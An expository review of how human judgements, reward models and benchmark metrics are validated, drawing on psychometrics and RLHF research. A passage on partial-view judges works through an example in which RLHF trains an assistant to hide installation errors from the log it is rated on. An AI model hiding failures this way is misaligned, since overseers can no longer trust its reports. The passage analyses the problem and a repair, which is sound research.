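Better outputs can lower the ceiling set by human agreement. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) compares the majority verdicts of random halves of a listening panel. The two halves agreed 81 per cent of the time on synthetic speech with audible faults, but only 53 per cent, barely better than chance, on clips from four current commercial systems. A crowd's quick preferences are therefore least informative for comparing strong systems, which developers most need to tell apart.

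How disagreement affects the human standard depends on its cause. If it is random error, more data will average it out. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models kept their accuracy until the researchers had randomly flipped 30 to 40 per cent of the training labels. Real disagreement, though, is often systematic. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found opposed preferences on 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in another. Over three-quarters of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. When one annotator wants 53 words on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace and another wants 356, more votes would show which preference is more common but would not establish which is right.

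Reward models tend to hide disagreement among annotators. One model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave the response it ranked higher an 84 per cent chance of being preferred on pairs where annotators agreed, and still gave it a 76 per cent chance on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

Zhu and colleagues found that the majority preferences of the designers in their study seldom ran in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They argue from this that the designers share a weak common taste and do not form camps. But two camps with opposite tastes would also produce no circles, because the larger camp would win every vote with a consistent order.

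Sometimes the labels look doubtful. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) studied a reward model that contradicted 26 per cent of the human labels in its own training data. When they had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs, it agreed with the human labels on 86 per cent of the pairs that the reward model ranked as labelled both before and after training on that data, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs that it ranked the opposite way both times. Either many of those labels are bad or the two models share a bias, and measuring agreement with the labels can't show which.

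### Preference labels and checked answers

A benchmark can avoid this problem where a program can check the answer. The second half of Frick and colleagues' benchmark has 2,555 prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, with 32 responses to each. A reward model passes a comparison if it scores a correct response above an incorrect one. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model, passed 70 per cent of comparisons on general knowledge and 49 per cent on code, the latter about the same as chance. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) uses two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, with pairs where factual correctness decides which response is better, and adds correctness checks to an ordinary preference score.

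Benchmarks based on Arena votes measure how well a reward model predicts quick ratings. Those based on checked answers measure part of semantic fidelity, on tasks that have such answers, but they can't be used to determine whether the tenant's summary should mention the window.

Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on preference labels or on correctness labels better predicts the results of training. They used nine reward models to train nine versions of one language model, then collected 12,190 votes on the versions' responses. Accuracy on preference labels was the better predictor. But both the labels and the votes came from Chatbot Arena, so this is evidence that one measure of human approval predicts another. When the researchers adjusted the votes for the style of the responses, the preference measures predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness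 measures did no worse.

### Different rewards behind the same choices

A reward model's scores can match people's choices perfectly without showing what the model rewards. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two answers about mitochondria. A reward model scores the first 1.23 and the second −0.92, which matches the choice a person would make. But the first answer is both more accurate and shorter, so the scores don't show which quality the model rewards. To separate the two explanations, the test would have to include a case where the more accurate answer is longer.

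*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what would remain uncertain about the reward even with unlimited data. It counts the remaining ambiguity as harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use.

Under the Bradley-Terry model it is harmless, because how often people choose one summary over another reveals the gap between the two scores. If people choose summary A over summary B 73 times in 100, A's score is about 1 higher. Enough comparisons determine the total reward of every possible course of events, apart from a constant that affects no decision.

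That depends on people being inconsistent in exactly the way the formula describes. If a judge is always consistent, their choices show only how they rank the outcomes. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 for three outcomes then fit the same choices as scores of 3, 1 and 0. Suppose an agent can either take the middle outcome for certain or toss a coin between the best and the worst. The coin toss has an average score of 1.5 under both sets of scores, so the agent should take the middle outcome under the first set and toss the coin under the second.

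### A judge who sees only the log

A judge who sees only part of what happened creates a worse problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses judges who guess what they can't see and then choose based on the value they expect.

Suppose the website has an AI assistant install new software, and a judge rates its work from the log. The installation succeeds half the time. The assistant can run the installation normally, run it with error messages hidden, or not attempt it. When the log is blank, the judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure and an 80 per cent chance that the assistant did not attempt the installation. The judge therefore values a blank log at 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 3 = 2.

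| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success message | 10 | 10 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error message | 0 | 0 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −2 | 2 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 3 | 2 |

Running the installation normally is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5 on average, and hiding errors is worth (10 − 2)/2 = 4. But to the judge, hiding errors appears to be worth (10 + 2)/2 = 6. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 88 times in 100. With a full view, the same person would do so 12 times in 100. RLHF on these choices trains the assistant to hide errors, and more comparisons only train it to do so more precisely. Giving the judge an hour with the log wouldn't help either. A more suspicious judge would help, because hiding errors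 is no longer rewarded once the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 60 per cent.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better than the best one because the judge overestimates it more. Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which they call *overjustification*. If the judge doubts every blank log, an assistant may add unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

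They assume that the same events always produce the same log, and prove that if the policy that looks best is not the best one, it must show at least one of these faults. Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, which can happen only if the judge overestimates more or underestimates less.

### Modelling what the judge believed

The proposed repair is to interpret each choice in light of what the judge believed. Let $x$ be the value of a hidden failure and $y$ the value of no attempt. Developers who know the judge's beliefs can treat the score of 2 for a blank log as an average:

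$$0.2x + 0.8y = 2$$

The true values, $x = -2$ and $y = 3$, solve this equation, but so do $x = 10$ and $y = 0$, which would make a hidden failure as good as a success. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. More comparisons between the same kinds of log cannot remove it, but new information can. For example, if the judge also rates logs that openly report no attempt, those ratings give $y = 3$, and the equation then gives $x = -2$.

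The repair depends on getting the beliefs right. If developers assume 21 per cent instead of 20, $x$ is about −1.8, which does no harm, but if they assume 50 per cent, $x$ is 1 and the assistant goes back to hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward if no ambiguity remains. In four toy cases with a simulated judge, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the belief-aware version found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained.

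A real judge would be much harder to model. The theory assumes one person with fixed values, whose choices follow the formula and whose beliefs about every possible course of events are known. People don't hold beliefs that detailed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead models which features of an outcome a judge cares about and how strongly the judge believes each one is present.

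In a simple special case, the paper's method is ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model is given only what the judge saw. It would learn that a blank log is worth 2, not that a hidden failure is. Developers would then have to hope that it scores complete records correctly, which the paper says is possible in theory.

Partial views are not the only cause of mistaken approval. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, for example, had little time. But a partial view can mislead even an expert with plenty of time, so an "informed" judgement requires access to what happened as well as skill and time.

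### Reward models as metrics

If human judgement is the standard, every automatic scorer needs checking against it, whatever its purpose. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of instrument. Both give text a score meant to match human judgement, though developers use reward models to train a system and metrics to grade it. Yet by his count, fewer than 10 per cent of the papers each field cites come from the other.

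Gehrmann ran two small experiments to show what is lost through the separation. In the first, he tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on a reward-model benchmark for hard translation comparisons. For translations into Chinese, the metric chose the version that people had rated higher in 86 per cent of cases, against 80 per cent for GPT-4o, but it did much worse for translations into English. In the second, he asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The best model reached a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements, while an older metric trained for the task reached 0.59. Two of the language models agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the human raters, so the models' agreement was not evidence that they were right.

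He recommends that both fields validate their scorers the same way, with good human data, clear definitions of what the raters are judging, rules for ties and checks on whether the size of a score means anything. Metrics researchers also distinguish between ranking whole systems and ranking individual outputs, because a scorer can be much better at one than the other. Frick and colleagues' best reward model matched only two-thirds of individual votes, but its ranking of 20 language models correlated at 0.93 with the ranking from people's votes.

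Gehrmann stops short of merging the two fields, because a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure. The website could validate two summary scorers against the same careful readers, but it should train on one and grade with the other. Even then, if both scorers were trained on the judgements of readers who never saw the fifth paragraph, both could give high scores to a summary that leaves out the window.

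## The case for several measures: convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists knew that two measures can agree and both be wrong long before anyone trained a reward model. In the early 1950s, an American Psychological Association committee tried to decide what a test's developers should investigate before publishing it. The usual check was to correlate the test with a criterion, an outcome everyone accepts as the thing of interest. For example, an employer can compare aptitude test scores with later job performance. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked what to do when no such criterion exists.

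One of their examples is a test of "compulsive rigidity" that checks whether patients count the dots in a figure. The obvious criterion is a psychiatrist's rating, but the psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid for straightening a desk blotter. That is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so it makes little sense to treat the rating as the standard and question only the test.

Cronbach and Meehl instead work out what else should be true if the test measures what its name implies. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since an ambitious student would sweat too. But the scores also correlate at 0.55 with how much a painful electric shock disrupts a student's thinking, and at 0.45 with fraternity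 brothers' ratings of tenseness. Ambition explains neither result well. The scores also have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although they should if the test measured ambition. Anxiety explains the results better overall, although a later result could still overturn that interpretation.

They called such a set of predictions a *nomological network*, meaning the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. A prediction may fail because of a fault in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

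A network can give people reason to reject the judgement it was built on. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. They later found that observers agreed more about the mercury than about their own sensations, and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Today, if a thermometer reading conflicts with how hot something feels, most people trust the thermometer. This complicates the case for human judgement as the standard, because measuring summaries may have to start with careful readers' judgements but later move beyond them. Trusting a scorer over those readers would require evidence comparable to the consistent melting points.

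Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough limits on what a score contains. The square of the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. If a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, about 36 per cent is probably relevant. The relevant share lies between 36 and 84 per cent. This range is wide, but it is more informative than calling the test "valid".

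### Agreement that comes from the method

There is no fixed procedure for drawing a nomological network, so two researchers could draw different ones. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied a procedure for testing validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They observe that every score combines the property of interest, which they call a trait, with the method used to measure it. Two scores can therefore correlate because they share a trait or a method, and researchers who use only one method can't tell which.

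In one of their examples, interviews produced much of the pattern that seemed to support the theory that people have a general attitude towards authority. Among the 57 people interviewed, attitudes towards fathers correlated at 0.64 with attitudes towards bosses, as the theory predicts. But attitudes towards peers, who have no authority, correlated at 0.65 with attitudes towards fathers and 0.76 with attitudes towards bosses. When the researchers measured the same attitudes with a checklist of descriptive words, the interview and checklist measures of attitude towards the boss correlated at −0.10.

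A test can also fail by correlating too highly with measures of something else. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test included subtests on remembering faces, recognizing mental states and sense of humour. These correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. There was therefore no sign that what the social subtests had in common was separate from general ability.

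Convergent evidence alone would not have revealed this, because the social subtests correlated somewhat with one another. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and a table of all the correlations.

### Reading the matrix

Campbell and Fiske illustrate the table with invented numbers for three traits and three methods. In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, part of an online textbook on research methods, Trochim uses the same numbers for a study of schoolchildren. The traits are self-esteem (E), self-disclosure (D), which is how readily a child shares personal matters, and locus of control (L), which is how far a child believes that events depend on their own actions. The methods are a questionnaire the child fills in (Q), a teacher's rating (T) and a parent's rating (P).

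| | Q-E | Q-D | Q-L | T-E | T-D | T-L | P-E | P-D | P-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-E** | (0.89) | | | | | | | | |
| **Q-D** | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | | | | |
| **Q-L** | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | | | | |
| **T-E** | *0.57* | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | | | | |
| **T-D** | 0.22 | *0.57* | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | | | | |
| **T-L** | 0.11 | 0.11 | *0.46* | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) | | | |
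| **P-E** | *0.56* | 0.22 | 0.11 | *0.67* | 0.42 | 0.33 | (0.94) | | |
| **P-D** | 0.23 | *0.58* | 0.12 | 0.43 | *0.66* | 0.34 | 0.67 | (0.92) | |
| **P-L** | 0.11 | 0.11 | *0.45* | 0.34 | 0.32 | *0.58* | 0.58 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The numbers in parentheses form the *reliability diagonal*. Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are, for example when the same children take it twice. These numbers are the highest in the table, as Trochim says they should be.

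The numbers in italics form the *validity diagonals*, the correlations between different measures of the same trait. They have to be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further checks. Here they run from 0.45 to 0.67, so the matrix shows convergent validity. The remaining checks concern discriminant validity.

The nine correlations between the questionnaire and the teacher's ratings form a block. Above and below its italic diagonal are two *different-method triangles*, whose values pair different traits measured by different methods. Each italic value should exceed the others in its row and column within this block. For self-esteem, 0.57 easily exceeds 0.22, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.09. Campbell and Fiske remark that this requirement looks too obvious to state and that published tests often fail it.

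The *same-method triangles*, beside the reliabilities, provide a harder test. A measure of self-esteem should agree more with another measure of self-esteem than with a measure of something else that uses the same method. The questionnaire narrowly passes, since its self-esteem score correlates at 0.57 with the teacher's rating of self-esteem and at 0.51 with its own self-disclosure score. The teachers' ratings fail because their self-esteem ratings correlate at 0.68 with their self-disclosure ratings, more than with any other measure of self-esteem. Perhaps teachers form one general impression of each child that influences every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske thought this kind of failure was typical of real data.

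The last check is whether the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. Self-esteem and self-disclosure are the most closely related pair in all the triangles, so their relationship is probably a fact about the children and not an effect of the questionnaire.

No value in the table should be read alone. The block comparing teachers with parents has the highest agreement, at 0.67 for self-esteem, but its correlations between different traits are also high, from 0.32 to 0.43. Both methods rely on an adult's outside view of the child, which may raise every correlation in the block. The self-esteem value exceeds the average of its four comparison values by 0.29. In the questionnaire and teacher block, the self-esteem value is lower, at 0.57, but it exceeds the average of its comparison values by 0.41, so it is better evidence that the measures share something specific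 to self-esteem.

Real matrices are usually messier. Campbell and Fiske thought one study showed some of the best validity then available for personality ratings. In it, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness, but at 0.48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness. For "unshakable poise", self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at only 0.14.

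Researchers can also establish convergence more fully than discrimination. For convergence, Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly different methods as a sufficient minimum. But researchers can show that a trait is distinct only from the other traits in the matrix, not from every other trait. A measure of social poise might look very distinct beside a measure of aesthetic interests and much less so beside a measure of leadership. The most important choice in designing a matrix is therefore which other traits to include, and the calculations cannot correct a poor choice.

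If two measures of a trait disagree, one or both may be bad, or the trait may not be a single thing, in which case the concept needs revising. Campbell and Fiske did not want a summary statistic for the matrix, because they saw it as a guide to improving tests. Trochim thinks that this reliance on judgement, together with the need to measure every trait by every method, put researchers off.

### Noise makes different things look more different

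Unreliable measures correlate weakly even when the properties behind them are closely related, because random error has no reason to match. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between two measures, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, the corrected value is $0.60/\sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.80. If both reliabilities are only 0.60, the corrected value is 1.00, and the two measures differ only by noise. An observed correlation of 0.60 may therefore come from measures of two distinct properties or from two unreliable measures of the same property.

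In the schoolchildren's matrix, the correction matters most for locus of control, which has the least reliable measures. It raises the correlation between the questionnaire and the teachers' ratings from 0.46 to 0.58. But the teachers' ratings of locus of control still correlate more strongly with their ratings of the other two traits, at 0.67 and 0.65 after correction, so unreliability does not explain why the locus-of-control ratings failed the same-method test.

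The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If a teacher fills in both ratings in a bad mood, the mood lowers both and inflates the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further. A corrected value above 1, which no real correlation can reach, often means that the errors are related or that a reliability estimate is too low.

### Factor models, ratios and cut-offs

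Later researchers wanted estimates of how much each trait and each method contributes. The standard approach treats the score for trait $i$ by method $j$ as a sum:

$$X_{ij} = \lambda_{ij} T_i + \mu_{ij} M_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $T_i$ is the unobserved trait, $M_j$ is the influence of the method, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. The weights $\lambda_{ij}$ and $\mu_{ij}$ are how strongly the score depends on the trait and the method, and a program estimates them by matching the observed correlations as closely as possible.

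The fullest version of this model allows traits to correlate with traits and methods with methods. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that fitting it often produces no stable solution or impossible results such as negative variances, even on simulated data made to fit the model. Simpler versions are more stable, but they rely on assumptions about methods, such as that different methods never share an influence. Experts have not agreed on which version to use.

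More elaborate statistics also cannot make up for methods that are too alike. Campbell and Fiske discuss Philip Vernon's analysis of four tests that used verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. Vernon attributed about 61 per cent of the systematic variation to something common to all four tests, about 21 per cent to the form of the question and about 11 per cent to the subject matter. The common part might be real competence people had picked up in workshops, or it might come from the multiple-choice format and answer sheets that all four tests used. Separating these explanations would require traits and methods that differ more.

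Marsh and colleagues propose repeating the 1959 comparisons with better inputs. They use several questions for each combination of trait and method, estimate the correlations with measurement error removed, and then test statistically whether the validity values exceed the others. They demonstrate this with data from 18,047 students on five properties, such as interest and achievement, measured in mathematics and four sciences. The school subject serves as the method, although it is not really a nuisance to be removed. Campbell and Fiske had already noted that whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, a tendency to agree with every statement distorts the results of many questionnaires, but some psychologists want to study that tendency itself. The length of a summary could also be either a trait or a method, depending on whether the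 website's readers care about it.

A popular shortcut is the *heterotrait-monotrait ratio*, which divides the average correlation between measures of different traits by the average correlation between measures of the same trait. A ratio near 1 means that the measures hardly distinguish the traits. *Unveiling the Dark* uses it to compare two questionnaires on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In the schoolchildren's matrix, the cross-method correlations average 0.29 between self-esteem and self-disclosure and 0.60 within each trait, so the ratio is about 0.48.

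Researchers often treat 0.85 or 0.90 as the limit, but a single limit is hard to defend because the ratio depends on which measures are used. For the same two traits, it is 0.39 using only the questionnaire and the teachers, and 0.64 using only the teachers and the parents. The acceptable value also depends on how closely the two properties are actually related. Height and weight are different properties, yet they correlate at about 0.8 among people in general. The same correlation between honesty and popularity would be alarming.

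The choice of cases also affects all these numbers. If a carpenter uses a ruler and a laser to measure a hundred planks of the same length, the readings will differ only because of measurement error, so the two sets will be nearly uncorrelated even though both instruments work. Campbell and Fiske warn that restricting a sample's range lowers correlations, and that the distortion is worse when the restriction affects some traits more than others.

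### Correlation and cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that the whole approach relies on correlation when validity depends on causation. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For example, height and weight correlate strongly, so readings from bathroom scales would agree quite well with a tape measure, but no amount of agreement would make the scales a measure of height.

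The scales would fail the matrix's test if weight were included as a second trait, but someone would have to think of including it. With an unfamiliar construct, the equivalent of weight may be something nobody has named.

A better answer is to treat the causal definition as what validity means and the matrix as one source of evidence for it. Experiments are another source, and Cronbach and Meehl already recommended them. A researcher could, for instance, tell one group to answer truthfully and another to "make yourself look good to an employer", then compare their scores. If the instruction changes the scores a lot, the test is partly measuring the impression people want to give. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching people take a test. If students get mathematics questions wrong because they misread them, their low scores don't show that they are bad at mathematics.

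Psychologists can seldom change one attribute of a person without changing others, but this is much easier with text. An editor can remove the mention of the broken window from a summary, keep the summary's length and tone the same, and see whether the score drops. This experiment tests Borsboom and colleagues' causal condition more directly than any correlation does. But someone still has to decide which changes to try, and a scorer that responds to the window may also respond to many other things.

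### Constructs whose parts are unrelated

Using the matrix also means assuming that good measures of the same thing agree, which isn't always true. A health index, for example, might add up scores for eyesight, lung function, blood pressure and joint mobility. Someone with poor eyesight can have excellent lungs, so the parts need not correlate. Dropping the part that agreed least with the others would make the index more consistent but a worse summary of health. Cronbach and Meehl similarly warned that high internal consistency can lower a test's validity.

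Suppose a health index gives equal weight to four uncorrelated parts: eyesight, lung function, blood pressure and joint mobility. One clinic measures only the first two, and another measures only the last two. Each clinic's score correlates at about 0.71 with the full index, but the two scores don't correlate with each other. At least one clinic's measure therefore fails the usual convergent test, even though each covers half of the construct.

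Under the causal definition, such an index is not a measurement, because no underlying quantity called health produces the four scores. The designers create the total by choosing the parts and their weights. The reasonable response is to apply the matrix to each part instead of the total. Two ways of measuring blood pressure should agree, and so should two ways of measuring eyesight. Correlations can't determine how much each part should count, because that is a decision about priorities.

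The quality of a summary may well be a composite like this. Accuracy, coverage and readability can vary separately, so weak agreement between two tests of quality might mean that one test is bad, or only that the tests weight these parts differently. Researchers should decide whether they mean a single property or a composite before they collect scores. Otherwise, they can explain away any disagreement afterwards.

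### Whether validity belongs to the test or to its use

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick developed this idea into what became the dominant view, that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of the scores. He included the social consequences of using a test in that judgement. Michael Kane made the idea more practical by asking test users to write out the argument that leads from a score to a decision and to find evidence for each step.

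For the website, such an argument might claim first that a high score means the summary is faithful, then that this also holds for new posts, and finally that it still holds after a policy has been trained on the score. A matrix computed on existing summaries supports the earlier steps but provides very little evidence for the last one.

Borsboom and colleagues think validity theory has become too complicated, and they want "validity" to describe the test itself. Part of this dispute is about vocabulary. A thermometer in the mouth responds to temperature as it should, but it is a poor guide to fever if the patient has just drunk hot tea. We can call the thermometer valid and the conclusion wrong, or we can say the thermometer is not valid for that use. Either way, someone has to know about the tea to interpret the reading correctly. But for a score that will become a training target, defining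 validity in terms of use is safer, because training changes the texts being scored.

### Carrying the approach to AI evaluation

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) proposed applying the multitrait-multimethod table to metrics of machine-generated text, such as scores for the coherence or fluency of a summary. If metrics with different names correlate highly, they might all reflect one common factor.

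Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, credit that proposal and several later ones, including papers led by Wallach, Alaa, Salaudeen and Bean in 2025, and adapt the method to 56 existing benchmarks. They identify two obstacles. The first is that the concepts are often vague, so when two "reasoning" benchmarks disagree, one may be bad, or their designers may mean different things by reasoning. The second is that few if any benchmarks have passed a check of construct validity, so there is no trustworthy benchmark to compare a new one with.

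Their solution is to group benchmarks with similar stated aims under a common label. They then test whether benchmarks with the same label rank AI models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels do. This avoids relying on any single benchmark as the standard. However, the existing benchmarks don't measure every concept by every method, so the researchers could test for method effects only in parts of the collection.

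Other papers apply the 1959 criteria more directly. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) uses them on language models that play users with given personalities. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, three language models serve as the methods, each rating 1,626 occupations on six types of vocational interest. Their ratings of the same type correlated at 0.95 on average, while correlations between different types averaged close to zero, which fits the criteria well. But the models had overlapping training data and worked from the same prompt, and the paper cautions that the result measures agreement across models, not accuracy.

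## Whether a more accurate reward trains a better model

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark and train on one that scores well. This assumes that a reward model with high fidelity also has high optimizability. If that were true, measuring the two separately in a matrix would be redundant, and the website could test its summary scorer on ranked pairs and skip most of the expensive training runs.

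Razin and colleagues argue against the assumption that a more accurate reward model trains a better model, using theorems about how training proceeds and experiments on small language models. They consider accuracy alongside the spread of a reward model's scores, which cannot be determined from its rankings.

### Two rewards for three summaries

A reward model's accuracy here means its agreement with the intended reward on pairs of outputs, and it depends on where the pairs come from. *On-policy* accuracy uses outputs sampled from the policy being trained, while *off-policy* accuracy, which most benchmarks measure, uses a fixed collection of outputs from other sources.

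*Reward variance* measures how far apart the scores are for outputs that the policy $\pi$ is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score for the prompt $x$, and $y$ and $y'$ are two outputs drawn independently from the policy.

Suppose the summarizer writes summaries A, B and C of a post equally often, and the intended reward scores them 1, 0 and −1. A *flat* reward model that scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0 ranks all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100 per cent, but the variance of its scores is only about 0.00007. A *steep* reward model that scores them 1, −1 and 0 wrongly ranks C above B, so its accuracy is 67 per cent, but the variance of its scores is 0.67, ten thousand times as high.

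Multiplying the flat scores by 100 would remove the difference. But engineers often set one scale for all posts, and the flat reward model may already spread its scores widely on other posts.

### How a correct ranking can train slowly

RLHF usually relies on *policy gradient* methods, which sample outputs and make those with above-average scores more likely. In the simplest case, each output has one adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Ignoring the drift penalty, training raises the logit of output $y$ at the rate

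$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

For summary A, this is 1/3 × 1, or 0.33, under the steep reward and 1/3 × 0.01, or 0.0033, under the flat one. An output that the policy almost never writes gets a weak push whatever its score, because its probability multiplies the whole expression.

A slow start would matter little if the push soon grew. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't grow quickly, because low variance also shrinks the higher-order terms that would make it grow. The time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount therefore has a floor:

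$$t \;\ge\; c \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is computed under the starting policy $\pi_0$ and averaged over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on the size of the desired gain, the drift penalty, the maximum output length and how sensitive the network is to changes in its parameters. The floor applies to gains in both the intended reward and the training reward.

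Because of the cube root, a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum training time tenfold, and halving the variance raises it by only 26 per cent. High variance doesn't guarantee fast training, because training may take far longer than the minimum.

Two further theorems use a simplified policy with a separate logit for every output. In one, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the intended reward, while training with a very inaccurate one takes a time proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$ for some good output $y$. If there are 1,000 possible outputs, the inaccurate model may rank as few as 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly. It succeeds because it gives a good output the top score by a wide margin and its errors are all among outputs that training soon makes rare, so the result does not justify ignoring accuracy. Razin and colleagues add that at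 almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly.

The other theorem shows why the best reward depends on the starting policy. Suppose summaries A and D are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to D. A policy that often writes A and almost never D learns quickly from the reward for A and gets hardly any signal from the reward for D. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes D and almost never A. The two policies can start with the same average intended reward, so the difference doesn't depend on one being more capable.

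### The experiment with a compressed reward

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a stand-in for the intended reward and relabelled all the comparisons with it. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of ranked responses. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This compressed reward keeps every ranking correct but gives almost no signal on those prompts.

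| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Trained on 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Trained on 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Intended reward, compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
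| Intended reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers scaled every reward to have a total variance of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help a policy choose between answers. Only about a quarter of the intended reward's variance came from differences between answers to the same prompt, a smaller share than for any of the five trained models.

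Training on the compressed reward raised the intended reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models even raised the intended reward faster than training directly on the uncompressed intended reward.

The correlations below relate each property to the gains after one epoch, which in the researchers' software covers half of the prompts.

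| Property of the reward | Correlation with gain in training reward | Correlation with gain in intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Variance alone predicts how fast the training reward rises. Adding accuracy helps predict the intended reward, because a policy that increases an inaccurate reward achieves less of what its designers wanted.

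These correlations come from only six rewards, and the negative one for on-policy accuracy depends on the compressed reward, which the researchers built to make the point. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy give the same ranking and correlate at 0.999, so those five can't show which property explains the training results. Only the compressed reward separates the two, because it scores different responses nearly the same on half of the prompts.

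In a follow-up with the smaller Pythia-1B, the researchers first trained the policy on the same data as the reward models. The variances of the five trained models then ranged only from 0.685 to 0.755 and no longer followed on-policy accuracy. The correlation with gain in intended reward was 0.26 for variance, 0.05 for on-policy accuracy and 0.29 for the combined measure. Across four such replications, including this one, the correlation for variance ranged from 0.26 to 0.41, well below the original 0.83. The combined measure correlated more strongly in the other three, at 0.73 to 0.89.

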